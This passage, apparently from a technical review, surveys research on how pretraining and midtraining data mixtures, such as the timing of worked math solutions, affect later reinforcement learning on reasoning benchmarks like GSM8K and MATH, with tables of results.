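The 150-million-parameter model from the earlier test on mathematical text predicted GSM8K solutions best when worked solutions made up 20% of its training data, though 10% did almost as well. Huang and colleagues then kept the overall share at 20% and varied when they introduced the solutions. Each run had 10,000 steps, and the model trained only on web pages for the first part.

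| Steps before the solutions began | Share of solutions afterwards | Error on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.744 |
| 2,000 | 25% | 1.754 |
| 4,000 | 33% | 1.771 |
| 6,000 | 50% | 1.853 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 2.411 |

Delaying the reasoning data never helped, and Huang and colleagues recommend mixing it in from the beginning. But waiting through the first 40% of the run raised error very little. The large increases came when the model had to read all its solutions in a short stretch with little or no other text mixed in, much as in Baek and colleagues' fine-tuning. The table is therefore stronger evidence against concentrating the solutions than against starting them late. It also covers only prediction error in a very small model. Huang and colleagues leave the effect on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to future work.

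### Repairing a model in midtraining

Reinforcement learning had worked well on Alibaba's open Qwen models and badly on Meta's Llama, which prompted Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) to compare the two in *OctoThinker*. They gave Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with 3 billion parameters, the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Qwen's scores improved substantially and its answers grew longer. Llama learned to open with a boxed final answer and then repeat itself until it hit the limit of 4,096 tokens, and its GSM8K score fell.

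They suspected the pretraining data, but neither company had disclosed enough about its data for them to check. So they continued Llama's training on mathematical text and repeated the reinforcement learning. With 20 billion tokens of FineMath, the collection of educational web pages that had raised MATH scores in an earlier study, the gains after reinforcement learning were only marginal. With the same amount of MegaMath-Web-Pro, a more refined collection of mathematical pages, they were large. They then extended the training on a larger collection of this kind, which a language model had cleaned up. The base models at 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same, but the second did better after reinforcement learning, so models with similar base scores can differ in how well they do after further training.

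For the final models, Wang and colleagues used 200 billion tokens, of which 72.5% were mathematical web pages, 10% general web pages, 12.5% code or text with code blocks, and 5% questions with short worked answers. They used a further 20 billion tokens, of which 30% were worked solutions that were long, short or a mix of both, depending on the version. The table shows the scores before reinforcement learning for the version with both.

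| Parameters | GSM8K: Llama → after 200 billion → after 220 billion | MATH: Llama → after 200 billion → after 220 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.7 → 30.9 → 42.4 | 4.3 → 18.3 → 28.5 |
| 3 billion | 30.5 → 56.0 → 64.4 | 8.2 → 24.9 → 31.8 |
| 8 billion | 55.1 → 71.3 → 77.4 | 21.4 → 37.0 → 44.8 |

After the same kind of reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter version trained on long solutions matched Qwen2.5. This is good evidence that later training can make up for what early pretraining lacked, but the comparison has no control trained on 220 billion tokens of ordinary text. Some of the worked solutions in the last phase also derive from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, so part of the gain on those tests may come from having seen similar questions.

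Adding the missing skills also took far more than a short post-training stage. *Physics of Language Models* reports that fine-tuning a whole model fails to add missing retrieval and reasoning skills unless it lasts about as long as pretraining, which makes it continued pretraining. Its models with 8 billion parameters began to link two facts without written steps, even in the simplest form, only after a trillion tokens. It recommends including reasoning examples early in pretraining and mixing them with the other training data. OctoThinker also supports more next-token training as the remedy, but shows that this training can come late.

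### What reinforcement learning needs from the base model

Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards a model for a correct final answer and makes the steps that led to it more likely. A model that never reaches a correct answer gets no reward to learn from. Suppose a model tries each problem 16 times. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the model solves about 28% of the problems at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁶). If the chance is 0.01%, it solves only about 0.16% of them, so training has almost no correct attempts to reinforce.

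Reinforcement learning can improve a model that starts with very little reasoning ability. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied it to a model with 1 billion parameters at many points during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs started between 4 and 10 billion tokens brought no improvement, and part of the gain came from learning the answer format, which the reward also covered. The pretraining text was also unusually technical, with 20% mathematics, 5% scientific papers and 2% StackExchange. The experiment shows that very little pretraining on such a mixture can be enough for gains on school word problems, but not whether a mixture without those ingredients would be.

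On the harder MATH problems the mixture mattered more. Bansal and colleagues tried to improve the starting point in two ways. They trained a model four times as large on the same 50 billion tokens, and separately trained the small model on 60 billion tokens, with the extra 10 billion heavy in mathematics and reasoning. The large model started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning than the original small model. The small model with extra mathematics gained substantially more. This is the clearest evidence that the pretraining mixture changes what post-training can achieve, although a control with 10 billion extra tokens of ordinary text would have made it stronger.

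Comparisons of finished models show the same dependence less clearly. In *DataFlex-RL* (2026), the same reinforcement learning recipe raised the average score on 12 tests from 42.0% to 49.8% for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and from 10.9% to 21.1% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Llama gained more points but finished far below where Qwen had started. The two companies that trained these models have not published their pretraining mixtures, so outsiders cannot tell whether code, mathematics or something else made the difference. The leading laboratories do not publish theirs either, so the evidence on how mixture and post-training interact comes from open models, most of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

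Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by studying chess instead of language. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and rewarded them for solving puzzles. A model's error at the end of pretraining was a good predictor of its score after reinforcement learning. Within the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a fixed number of points, and that number grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. More pretraining therefore led to both a higher starting score and faster improvement during reinforcement learning. When total compute was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement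 learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter model that they trained on mathematical text and tested at points from 10 to 200 billion tokens. That test varied the amount of mathematics but not the mixture, so it does not show what a model trained without any mathematics would do.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can add an ability or only strengthens one that is already there. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite a 2025 project called ProRL, whose researchers argue that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails on even after a great many attempts. Other teams find that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to succeed at the first attempt but hardly increases the number of problems it can solve in many attempts, such as 32. In the chess experiments, the training amplified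 correct moves that the model already preferred on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Bansal and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to whether the model is fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, the share of GSM8K problems solved within 32 attempts rose. When they fine-tuned the model first, fine-tuning raised that share and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly.

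A gap in the base model may also take little training to fill if the model already has the component skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes tests of three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on combining skills in ways they had not practised. One version of Google's Gemma solved only 6 of 2,000 training problems in 64 attempts at each, so reinforcement learning had almost no complete solutions to reinforce. Adding 100 or 300 worked examples of such combinations beforehand produced more complete solutions and led to larger gains, although the size of the effect depended on the number of examples.

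Pretraining-style text can still matter during reinforcement learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixed midtraining data into the reinforcement learning stage, which preserved general knowledge but somewhat reduced programming accuracy. Removing the code from that data improved programming accuracy when the data's share stayed constant, but made little difference when the share changed on a schedule. Replacing the code with verified programming examples, under the schedule, increased the number of problems the model could solve given several attempts but did not improve its accuracy. Adding code late in training therefore did not reliably improve the model, even at programming.
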